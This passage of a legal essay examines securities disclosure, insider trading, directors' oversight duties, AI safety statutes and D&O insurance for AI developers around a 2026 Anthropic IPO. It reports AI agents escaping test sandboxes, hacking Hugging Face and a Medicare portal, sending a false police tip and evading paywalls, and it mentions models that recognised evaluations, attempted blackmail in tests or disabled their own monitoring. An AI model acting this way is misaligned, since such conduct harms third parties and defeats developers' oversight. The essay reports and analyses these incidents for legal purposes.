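Companies also cannot dismiss early evidence because it falls short of scientific proof. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy had received reports that some users lost their sense of smell. It argued that there were too few reports to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court refused to make statistical significance a fixed requirement, because reasonable investors, like doctors and regulators, act on weaker evidence. The court did not require companies to disclose every report. A single strange test result at an AI developer may not be material, but several results that point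 to the same failure in an important model could be, even before anyone understands the cause.

### Silence, half-truths and opinions

A company does not always have to disclose a fact, even a material one. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud, prohibits false statements and half-truths but imposes no general duty to speak. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a Macquarie subsidiary stored a high-sulfur fuel oil, and an international rule was about to restrict the oil's use in shipping. Macquarie did not discuss the rule. When it later announced a fall in storage contracts, its share price dropped 41%. The Supreme Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue over pure silence under Rule 10b-5's ban on false statements and half-truths, even where another SEC rule required the company to speak. They must identify a statement that the silence made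 misleading.

A listed AI company that says nothing about a model's safety may avoid a fraud claim. But if it tells investors that the model "passed our safety evaluations" without disclosing that the model had recognized the evaluations as tests, it has told a half-truth.

Registration statements face a stricter rule. Section 11 of the Securities Act covers not only false statements and half-truths in them, but also the omission of a material fact that SEC rules required, a difference the Supreme Court noted in *Macquarie*. Those rules require a discussion of material risks, so a company making a public offering cannot avoid liability by leaving out its most serious danger.

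Much of what a developer says about safety is opinion. The Supreme Court considered when opinions can create liability in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The court held that an opinion is not a false statement merely because it proves wrong. The speaker can still be liable if the speaker does not hold the opinion, if it contains a false fact, or if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that would change a reasonable reader's view of it.

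"We believe our safeguards are adequate" is an opinion of this kind. Investors would expect the company to have tested the safeguards and taken the results seriously. If its safety team had concluded that the safeguards did not work, the statement could mislead investors even if the chief executive sincerely disagreed. But the company need not report every dissent. The court observed that investors do not expect every known fact to support an opinion, and one junior researcher's objection would not usually make the statement misleading. Anthropic's admission that it makes judgment calls and may get them wrong carries much less legal risk than a claim that its models are safe.

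### Dangers that have already occurred

Risk factors typically use words like "may" and "could," which can mislead readers if the event described has already happened. In 2018 Google found that a software bug in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data for about three years. An internal memo warned that disclosing the bug would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed investors' claims over those reports to proceed.

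The same court went further in *In re Facebook Securities Litigation* (2023). Facebook had warned that third parties could misuse its users' data, although it knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had already done so. The court held that the warning could mislead investors even if Facebook did not yet know that the misuse would harm its business. The Supreme Court heard argument in the case but dismissed it in November 2024 without ruling. Some other federal courts are more lenient and read risk factors only as statements about the future. Investors could sue Anthropic in California, where the stricter approach applies.

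Press accounts conflict on whether Anthropic's filing says its existing models have shown blackmail-like behavior. Mills reported that Anthropic acknowledged such behavior by existing AI models, including its own. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reported that the warning concerned future systems and that the company did not claim Claude behaves this way now. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*, writing about the September draft, noted that the company listed some behaviors as possibilities even though researchers had already seen them, including attempts at blackmail by Claude 4 in 2025.

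A purely hypothetical warning about blackmail would share some of the defect the Ninth Circuit found in Facebook's warning, but Anthropic would have good answers. The 2025 results came from controlled tests and were already public, and a court would read the risk factors as a whole, including the account of the four models that broke into real systems. The court would also judge the registration statement as it stood when the shares went on sale in November, rather than the September draft.

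Anthropic is at greater risk of repeating Alphabet's mistake now that it is listed, because it must report every quarter and something it warned about in one report may have happened by the next. Lawyers who copy the previous quarter's risk factors without asking the safety team what has happened since could create liability even if no one intends to deceive.

### Who pays for an error in the registration statement?

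Before the offering, Anthropic could discuss existential risk with little legal risk. The State of AI contrasts that with a prospectus, where the company can be held liable for what it tells people who are deciding whether to buy. Section 11 makes the company liable for a material error even if the error was innocent. Investors may also sue everyone who signed the registration statement, every director, and the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares). Anthropic had 22 underwriters, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

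| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Registration statements | Any statement in connection with buying or selling securities |
| Possible defendants | The company, signers, directors, underwriters, and experts for the parts they prepared | Whoever made the misleading statement or took part in the fraud |
| Fault | None needed for the company; others may prove that they were diligent | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
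| Silence about a material fact | Unlawful if SEC rules required the fact | Generally lawful, unless it makes a statement misleading or an insider is trading |
| Damages | Based on the fall below the price paid, counting no more than the offering price | The loss that the fraud caused |

Directors and underwriters, but not the company, can defend themselves by proving due diligence. For most of the registration statement, they must show that they investigated reasonably and reasonably believed the statements were true. A federal court in New York applied this standard strictly in *Escott v. BarChris Construction* (1968). BarChris, which built bowling alleys, had overstated its financial health in its registration statement. One outside director had joined the board about a month before the offering and relied on the officers' assurances. The court held that he had not done enough, because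 the law makes no exception for new directors.

An AI company's directors should read the main results of its safety tests, question the people who ran them, and check that the prospectus matches what they hear. They do not have to repeat the tests. A director who knew only what the chief executive had said about a model would be in much the same position as the new director at BarChris. An exculpation clause would not protect a director here, because it covers fiduciary claims and not federal securities claims.

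For a buyer who still owns the shares, damages are the price paid, up to the offering price, minus the shares' value when the suit begins. If Anthropic's stock had fallen from $83 to $60 by then, each share bought in the offering could support a claim of $23, or about $26 billion for all 1.127 billion shares. The defendants could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the fall, such as a general decline in technology stocks. Investors must sue within a year of when they discovered the error or should have discovered it, and no later than three years after the offering.

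No investor appears to have sued over the prospectus since the listing. While the stock trades above $83, buyers would have almost nothing to recover in a Section 11 suit. Someone who bought at the first-day opening price of $111.50 and sold at $90 could not recover the loss under Section 11. They might recover it under Rule 10b-5, but only by proving fraud.

Anthropic also lacked the safe harbor for forecasts that listed companies usually have under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. The safe harbor generally protects a prediction that comes with meaningful warnings, or one whose maker did not actually know it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, where investors have no past public reports to check the company's predictions against. Courts may still find that specific warnings made a forecast in a prospectus harmless, which is one reason companies write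 such long risk factors. The statutory safe harbor can cover Anthropic's later forecasts, but not statements about present facts, such as what a model did in testing last month.

### Can a chief executive's stronger words make a milder prospectus misleading?

thezvi read the filing closely and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot." In his view it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated the problem of making AI behave as intended like a routine engineering matter, and understated the company's willingness to pay real costs for safety. Journalists who compared the filing with other prospectuses found its warnings extraordinary. Both judgments are reasonable, because other companies' lawyers do not write about extinction at all, while Amodei has written about it for years.

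The filing differs in tone from Amodei's September essay, which set a time frame for the internet takeover he feared. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* quotes the filing's best-known passage, a general statement that advanced AI could be catastrophic if companies fail to develop it responsibly. Investors learn more from a dated forecast than from a general statement of what could happen.

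A difference in tone rarely violates securities law, however. Courts ask whether a fact would have significantly changed the total mix of information available to investors, and Amodei's opinions were already part of that mix because newspapers around the world had reported his essay weeks before the sale. Investors would find it hard to argue that Anthropic had hidden its chief executive's fears from them. Under Section 11, a buyer who actually knew the truth cannot recover.

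The public statements could still help a plaintiff. If the prospectus had said that management considered a catastrophe remote, Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% would be strong evidence that management did not believe it. But Anthropic made no such claim in the passages journalists quoted. A plaintiff would have a much better case with private evidence, such as a safety report more alarming than both the essay and the prospectus. California also bans large AI developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

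Anthropic could have reduced the problem by including Amodei's estimate, the range of opinion among its senior researchers and the evidence behind both. Its lawyers probably had reasons not to, since a precise probability would be another statement to defend and nobody has a reliable method for calculating it. But investors were buying shares in a company whose leaders hold unusual beliefs about its future, and they would have learned more from a summary of those beliefs than from another page of general warnings.

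The company may face a greater legal risk if it does the opposite and sounds more cheerful in conversation than on paper. *Growth-slowdown dynamics*, by Hirsch, Muppidi and colleagues, reports that Anthropic emphasized AI's benefits, including its potential to cure diseases, in some meetings with prospective investors. That is fine if the rest of the presentation is fair. But if an executive had told a pension fund that the shutdown problem was solved, the warnings in the prospectus might not have protected the company, because buyers can also sue over misleading oral statements in an offering.

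### The quiet period

A company planning an offering generally may not offer its shares to the public before it files a registration statement. After filing, it may speak to investors, but it may make written offers only through a prospectus that meets the SEC's requirements. Lawyers call the time when these limits apply the quiet period, and it usually lasts until 25 days after trading begins. Congress wanted investors to rely on the prospectus rather than on publicity. The SEC interprets "offer" broadly to include statements that merely stimulate interest in the company. If the company breaks the rules, buyers may be able to return their shares for a refund.

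Anthropic announced its June submission under an SEC rule that permits a bare notice of a planned offering. Amodei published his essay on September 12, 44 days before the public filing. Another SEC rule protects statements that a company makes more than 30 days before it files, if they do not mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to prevent their further distribution during those 30 days. A confidential draft does not count as a filing for this purpose. The essay therefore met the timing condition, though an essay that stays online may not meet the condition on distribution.

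The essay was also probably not an offer, because few companies try to sell shares by predicting a disaster and because its subject was public policy, on which Amodei had often written before. A regulator could still argue that a warning about AI's power also advertises the product. Separate rules apply to private meetings with investors, and since 2019 any company may discuss a possible offering with large institutions before and after it files.

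Shortly before Google's 2004 offering, *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders. Google added the interview to its prospectus, which made it subject to the same liability as the rest of the document, and warned that buyers might have a right to return their shares. Anthropic was more careful after it filed, declining a Los Angeles Times columnist's request for comment and citing the quiet period.

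The quiet period does not excuse a company from disclosing a new danger. If Anthropic had discovered a serious failure in a model a week before the sale, it would have had to amend the prospectus and, if necessary, postpone the sale to give investors time to read the change. It could also have warned regulators and affected customers, because the rules restrict promoting shares, not giving emergency warnings.

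### The founders' sale

Anthropic itself sold most of the shares in the offering, but existing holders sold 23,648,646 shares at $83 each, for about $1.96 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026) reported that the company received none of that money. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* named Amodei and his six co-founders as sellers. The number of shares divides exactly by seven, which suggests that they were the only sellers and that each sold 3,378,378 shares, worth about $280 million before the underwriters' discount.

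Selling stock while warning about the product is lawful if buyers know what the sellers know, though it may look bad. Insiders who have material information that the public lacks must disclose it or refrain from trading. In a public offering, the disclosure belongs in the prospectus.

Suppose the founders had learned a week before the sale that an unreleased model had repeatedly disabled its own monitoring, and that the company would have to cancel a release on which its revenue depended. If they had sold without adding this to the prospectus, they would have committed securities fraud. The company would have been in at least as much legal trouble, because it was selling about $79 billion of stock through the same prospectus.

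A founder who has the same evidence as the public but privately draws a more pessimistic conclusion has no hidden fact to disclose. If the pessimism comes from confidential test results, the founder may not sell shares until investors have those results.

The size of a sale is some evidence of what the seller believed. Each founder kept shares worth more than $18 billion, so each sold less than 2% of their shares. People who expected the company to collapse soon would probably have sold more. But even a small sale is illegal if the seller knowingly uses undisclosed material information, and $280 million is enough to give someone a motive.

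Delaware law also lets a corporation recover the profits of a fiduciary who trades on its confidential information, under *Brophy v. Cities Service* (1949). In *Kahn v. Kolberg Kravis Roberts* (2011), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that the corporation can recover those profits even if it suffered no loss. The claim is for disloyalty, so an exculpation clause does not block it.

The founders will face the same question each time they sell. Many executives reduce the risk with a trading plan under Rule 10b5-1, which sets the dates or prices of future sales in advance. The executive must adopt the plan in good faith, without material undisclosed information, and then wait at least 90 days before the first sale. At an AI company, a single test can change what insiders know about a model, and a plan protects the founders only if they did not know of such a result when they adopted it.

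## What must directors do once the danger is acknowledged?

Even after telling investors about a danger, directors have a duty of oversight, which requires them to make a good-faith effort to learn about serious problems inside the company and respond to them. The Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* describes two ways directors can breach this duty. They may never set up a system that reports such problems to them, or they may have one and consciously ignore it and the red flags it produces.

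A shareholder who sues directors for failing to oversee a danger must show bad faith. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* quotes the courts' test as a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight. Directors who try to monitor the danger but do it clumsily have not breached their duty, but making no attempt is disloyal, and the exculpation clause in the company's charter does not protect directors from liability for disloyalty.

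Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, describes the standard as procedural. Directors need not understand how a language model produces an answer, but they must make a good-faith effort to supervise the company's reliance on it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI leaves the legal test unchanged but changes the evidence of good faith, because software increasingly determines which risks people notice. This applies especially to AI developers. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude for some of its safety research, so a report to its board on whether Claude is safe may rest partly on Claude's own work.

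### What the courts expect of a board

The duty takes its other name from Caremark International, a health care company that paid doctors who referred patients to it. Federal prosecutors considered some of the payments illegal kickbacks. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the wrongdoing. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing and the company promised closer supervision. He thought the shareholders had a weak case, but his opinion established that directors must try to make sure such information reaches them.

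Plaintiffs lost nearly all of these cases until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria. Three people died, and the company recalled everything it made and laid off more than a third of its workers. Inspectors and laboratory tests had been finding problems for years. Managers knew about them, but the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject and no rule for passing warnings up to it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed even though the shareholders had not shown that the directors received a specific warning. Blue Bell had generally followed food regulations, but this did not help the directors because those rules applied to the factory and did not keep the board informed. The case settled for $60 million.

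The Boeing 737 MAX case involved both kinds of breach. One of the airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed its nose down, and another crashed in Ethiopia five months later. The crashes killed 346 people. In *In re Boeing* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found that shareholders had alleged enough for their lawsuit to proceed. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and directors received no regular reports on it. After the first crash, they accepted management's assurances and treated the matter largely as a publicity problem. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with experience in aviation safety.

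*In re McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the company's head of human resources, had ignored widespread sexual harassment and committed some himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must watch for red flags in the areas they run, which for a chief executive means the whole company, and report them upward. Weeks later Laster dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the problem with new policies and training. The claim against Fairhurst then also failed, because directors who faced no liability could decide for themselves whether the company should sue him.

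An AI developer whose executives warn of catastrophe can hardly argue that model safety is a side issue for its board. The comparison with Blue Bell is closest for Anthropic, which sells little besides its models. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee of Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Directors with such a committee are unlikely to be liable for having no oversight system at all, provided the committee meets and the people who test the models can reach it between meetings.

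### Business risk is treated differently

Courts have refused to extend the duty of oversight to every danger that a board handles badly. After Citigroup lost billions of dollars on securities backed by risky mortgages, its shareholders argued that the directors had ignored plain signs of a collapsing housing market. Chancellor William Chandler dismissed that claim in *In re Citigroup* (2009). The signs pointed to a bad investment rather than illegal conduct, and he held that the duty does not make directors personally liable for misjudging business risk. If it did, judges would be reviewing the wisdom of business decisions, which the business judgment rule forbids.

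The SolarWinds case is closer to AI. SolarWinds sold network software to companies and government agencies. Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update that up to 18,000 customers received, and the company's stock fell by about 40%. Its directors had assigned cybersecurity to two committees, but the full board had apparently heard nothing about it for more than two years. In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity was critical to the business but dismissed the suit because the company had broken no law, the harm came from someone else's crime, and poor committee work did not amount to bad faith. He left open whether directors could be liable in some extreme case. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year.

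Directors who knowingly accept catastrophic AI risk are probably safe from an oversight claim if it is a business risk, like the risk from Citigroup's mortgages, but they are not safe if it is a matter of legal compliance. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis noted in May 2026 that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk (*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*).

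One argument for treating the danger as a compliance matter comes from injury law. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a conference presentation, argues that once a jury finds a product's design unreasonably dangerous, the board can no longer dismiss the danger as ordinary business risk. Its main example is *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, in which a Los Angeles jury in March 2026 held Meta liable for $4.2 million and YouTube for $1.8 million over addictive design that harmed a teenage user.

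This argument probably goes too far. Almost any large business risk can end in a lawsuit, and SolarWinds faced many. A verdict is a good reason for a board to ask questions, and a board that ignored one would look bad. But Delaware courts have treated knowingly breaking a law as disloyal, and that is different from paying damages for negligence.

A better argument starts from who does the harm. Criminals attacked SolarWinds, whereas in July 2026 OpenAI's own agents attacked someone else. Intentionally breaking into a computer system is a federal crime, but a company surprised by its agents' conduct may lack that intent. That excuse gets weaker with each incident, especially if the company keeps running the same kind of test with the same safeguards switched off.

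### Laws on catastrophic AI risk

Legislatures have since made part of the question easier. SB 53, the California law that requires developers to report safety incidents, took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

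- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. It must cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model will get around its overseers. The developer must then comply with the framework, which turns a once voluntary safety promise into a legal obligation. A board that knowingly lets the company break that promise is in a much worse legal position than Citigroup's directors were.

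New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach from January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois legislators took up the subject in SB 315. The EU's AI Act uses the broader term "systemic risk", which covers serious harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that could spread widely because of a model's capabilities or reach.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
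|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the fullest duties | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Similar to California | Those with a model that poses systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models, report serious incidents without undue delay |
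| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Directors may not choose to break the law and pay the state penalties, even though those penalties are tiny for companies of this size. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), which followed a coal mine explosion that killed 29 people, Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, wrote that directors may not have the company break the law for profit. A Delaware board that knowingly violated SB 53 to launch a model a month earlier would breach its duty of loyalty, even if the launch earned a thousand times the fine.

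However, these laws mostly regulate procedure. California's law does not prohibit a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A board that fully follows a weak framework complies with the statute. The European law also requires developers to reduce the risk, not just describe it. *Citigroup* still gives directors a strong defense against liability for the remaining danger that a company has assessed, disclosed and lawfully accepted.

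Shareholders' lawyers seem to be choosing their claims accordingly. *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a shareholder sued Alphabet's directors in a California federal court in November 2026, accusing them of ignoring red flags about AI. The alleged violations concern copyright and biometric information, where the law already sets limits and the company already faces suits, so the complaint does not depend on a catastrophe.

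### Were the 2026 incidents red flags?

OpenAI uses a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no connection to the outside world, to test whether its models can find and exploit security flaws. It had disabled some safeguards to see what the models could do. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by May 26, 2026, agents had reached the open internet through a software flaw, and that an internal team noticed. In early July, the agents compromised an internal software library and caused an outage, according to OpenAI's technical report.

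The AI agents then attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. They ran code on 41 of its production machines, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). OpenAI detected the activity on July 19 and told Hugging Face the next day.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, concluded that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The company conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." According to a New York Times report reproduced by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during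 testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to come out on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed.

A second incident came to light only because of the first. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and took data that was not public. OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of test and training runs and had documented the breach by August 12. The company did not notify the agency responsible until September 10, when it wrote to a public address for security tips (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said the company would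 now notify affected parties immediately (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of possible incidents (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)).

Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three outside organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites later reports that one Claude model sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and another got past a paywall to reach vote count data in Georgia.

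A red flag counts against directors only if it reaches them, and there is little public evidence of what reached OpenAI's board. The Times report concerns executives. If Altman, who is also a director, was among them, one director knew. The published accounts do not establish what anyone told the rest of the board before July, or when the board heard about Medicare. The directors almost certainly knew about the Hugging Face attack once it was world news, and by August 26 they could read the company's own technical report.

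It is easier to establish what Anthropic's directors knew, at least from October. Federal law requires a majority of a company's board to sign its registration statement. Anthropic's filing described unauthorized access to outside systems and said that models had been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The directors who signed the filing cannot plausibly deny knowing what it said. What the safety and risk committee heard in the spring is not public.

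On this evidence, the strongest oversight claim would be against the OpenAI executives who received the emails. They had a specific warning about their own area, they gave a commercial reason for not acting, and what they were warned about then happened. A claim that the directors ignored red flags would have to be based on what they did after July. OpenAI paused some work, tightened its network controls, and began centralizing its incident response. Those steps may prove inadequate, but a court would probably see them as a good-faith response.

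Shareholders may have a more promising claim that OpenAI's board had no working reporting system. At Blue Bell, managers knew about the problem and directors did not, which counted against the directors because it showed that bad news had no way of reaching them. OpenAI waited 29 days after documenting a breach of a foreign government's system to tell that government. If the board wasn't told during that time either, a shareholder would question whether its safety committee served any purpose.

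OpenAI did not clearly breach SB 53. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The California law requires a report when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce that behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI designed its tests to produce hacking, not escapes from its own sandbox, so lawyers could argue either way.

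### A shareholder's complaint, step by step

Suppose a pension fund owns stock in a publicly traded AI developer incorporated in Delaware. In March, one of the developer's models escapes from its sandbox, and safety staff warn the executives. In June, the same model disables a payment network for two days, and the company pays banks $3 billion.

The fund would start by demanding records, though a March 2025 amendment to Delaware law narrowed what it can get. It is now mainly limited to formal documents: the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, the materials directors received for decisions they made, recent financial statements and messages to shareholders, and questionnaires about directors' independence. The fund must describe its purpose and the records it wants with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. To get other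 documents, such as emails, it must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that they are essential. If the company kept no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

At an AI company, this rule excludes much of the best evidence, because safety staff tend to argue in chat messages rather than board papers. But minutes that barely mention safety can help the fund. In *Marchand*, the shareholder's case relied largely on minutes in which food safety hardly appeared. The fund can also use public sources, and AI developers have published a good deal about their own failures.

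The fund must then show that it owned stock when the wrong happened. Investors who first bought Anthropic shares in the November offering therefore cannot bring a derivative suit over the directors' handling of the tests that went wrong that spring. Employees and earlier investors who still hold their shares could bring one.

To control the lawsuit without first asking the seven-member board to sue, the fund must show that at least four directors are too exposed to liability to judge the matter impartially. The court counts the directors in office when the fund files the complaint. If three of them joined after the June attack, the fund would have to show this for all four of the others.

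To put those four at risk, the fund needs specific facts that support an inference of bad faith. Minutes showing that the board discussed growth at every meeting for a year and never discussed model safety would be good evidence. A memo to the directors about the March escape, followed by no questions and no change, would be stronger evidence. If the minutes show that the directors questioned the safety team, ordered a fix and were wrongly told that it worked, the case fails. Most oversight suits end at this stage, before the plaintiff can question any witnesses.

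If the fund's case proceeds, it must still show that the directors' bad faith caused the loss. The fund would argue that a response from the board in March would have prevented the June attack, and the directors would answer that the model might have escaped anyway. Recoverable losses could include the $3 billion, the cost of the investigation and any fines, but not the fall in the share price, which is the shareholders' own loss. No board could pay $3 billion, so in practice the parties would negotiate over the insurance. A settlement the size of Boeing's $237.5 million, which was among the largest of its kind, would cover about 8% of the loss.

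### The committee and auditor in the White House Accord

Boards may soon receive more information, whether or not they want it. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed an accord with President Trump in which they promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for the most advanced AI. The accord is voluntary, and no one can enforce it in court.

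The accord could affect directors' liability. A board with a functioning committee can answer a claim that it had no reporting system. But a director who has read an auditor's finding that a model's containment is inadequate can no longer plead ignorance. A shareholder may also be able to obtain the auditor's report through a records demand if the committee relies on it in making a decision. If a developer writes the accord's promises into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California's attorney general could enforce them.

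How well oversight works depends largely on who sits on the committee and what the auditor can see. Strine warns boards against giving all compliance work to the audit committee, whose members are usually chosen for their knowledge of finance. He recommends a committee built around how the company makes money, with directors who have watched the AI system at work and who encourage employees to voice doubts. Such a committee might have given the two OpenAI employees' emails a better hearing than executives with a release date to meet did. But SolarWinds' directors escaped liability despite making little use of their committees, so signing the accord and then holding two short meetings a year might be enough to satisfy Delaware law.

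### What changes in injury suits

People hurt by an AI system can sue the company for negligence without proving that a director was disloyal. They must show, among other things, that the company could have foreseen the harm. An executive's public warnings help them show this, because courts generally allow a party's own statements as evidence against it.

A general warning, such as Altman's that AI could escape human control, does not show that OpenAI knew of the particular flaw that injured a particular person. Internal warnings are far more useful to plaintiffs. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* discusses, the complaint alleges that GPT-4o's design fostered psychological dependency, and that OpenAI refused its safety team more testing time so that it could launch before a competitor. Seven other suits concern the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge,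 Canada. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence. Safety staff urged the company to tell the authorities. Its leaders closed the account but made no report, because the case did not meet their threshold of a credible and imminent threat.

Knowing about the danger can also increase the damages a company owes. California allows punitive damages if a plaintiff proves by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant consciously disregarded people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in that disregard or approved it. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), the evidence showed that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous and had decided against cheap repairs. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5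 million. Marcus compares the warnings at OpenAI to the Pinto case, and the comparison is fair if the emails concerned the same weakness that the agents later exploited. The public has so far seen only a summary of the emails.

Strine goes further and argues that a business that deploys AI without understanding how it typically behaves should have no defense when the AI hurts someone. Under that rule, a developer that admits it cannot fully predict its models' behavior would come close to conceding liability.

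Four nonprofit groups have already cited the warnings in an attempt to stop development altogether. On November 12, 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two others sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law. Their complaint quotes Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg on the dangers and cites Anthropic's filing and the summer's incidents. The plaintiffs seek an injunction instead of damages. They face two large obstacles that the executives' candor does not help them overcome. They must show that they themselves lost money or property, and they must persuade a judge that a court, rather than a legislature, should decide whether an industry may continue.

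### What changes in directors' insurance

Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance pays directors' legal costs and settlements. It matters most in derivative suits, because Delaware lets a company cover its directors' expenses in such a suit but not the settlement, which the company would be paying to itself. Policies normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a final judgment establishes it, so insurers often pay when the parties settle and no one admits bad faith.

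Companies buying directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance usually have to disclose events that could lead to a claim. A model's escape from its sandbox last month probably counts, while a chief executive's opinion about human extinction is too general. If the company hides the escape, the directors could lose their coverage. Disclosing it avoids that risk but gives the insurer a reason to charge more or exclude AI claims. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic had disclosed rising D&O costs and uncapped promises to compensate business partners.

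Exclusions may matter more than an insurance policy's price. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* advises policyholders to look for new AI exclusions in their D&O and other policies. Insurers have moved fastest on general liability policies, which cover injuries to outsiders. By the middle of 2026, they had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law.

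Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance commonly excludes claims for bodily injury, and the wording of that exclusion can decide whether directors are covered after a fatal AI accident. A policy with a narrow exclusion doesn't cover a suit by an injured person, but it can still cover a shareholder's derivative suit over the company's losses. If the policy excludes any claim "arising out of" bodily injury, directors might have no insurance for either suit. Directors who read their policies closely would then have a personal reason to ask about model safety, though some might prefer to leave the board.

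## May directors give up profit to slow down or withhold a model?

Directors concerned about a model's dangers may decide to fix it before release, sell it only to selected customers, or never release it. Each choice costs the company money, at least for a while, and the board's right to make that sacrifice depends on the company's legal form. Directors of an ordinary corporation, such as Alphabet or Meta, must justify it by its eventual benefit to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, may also give up profit for the sake of other people.

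### The craigslist case

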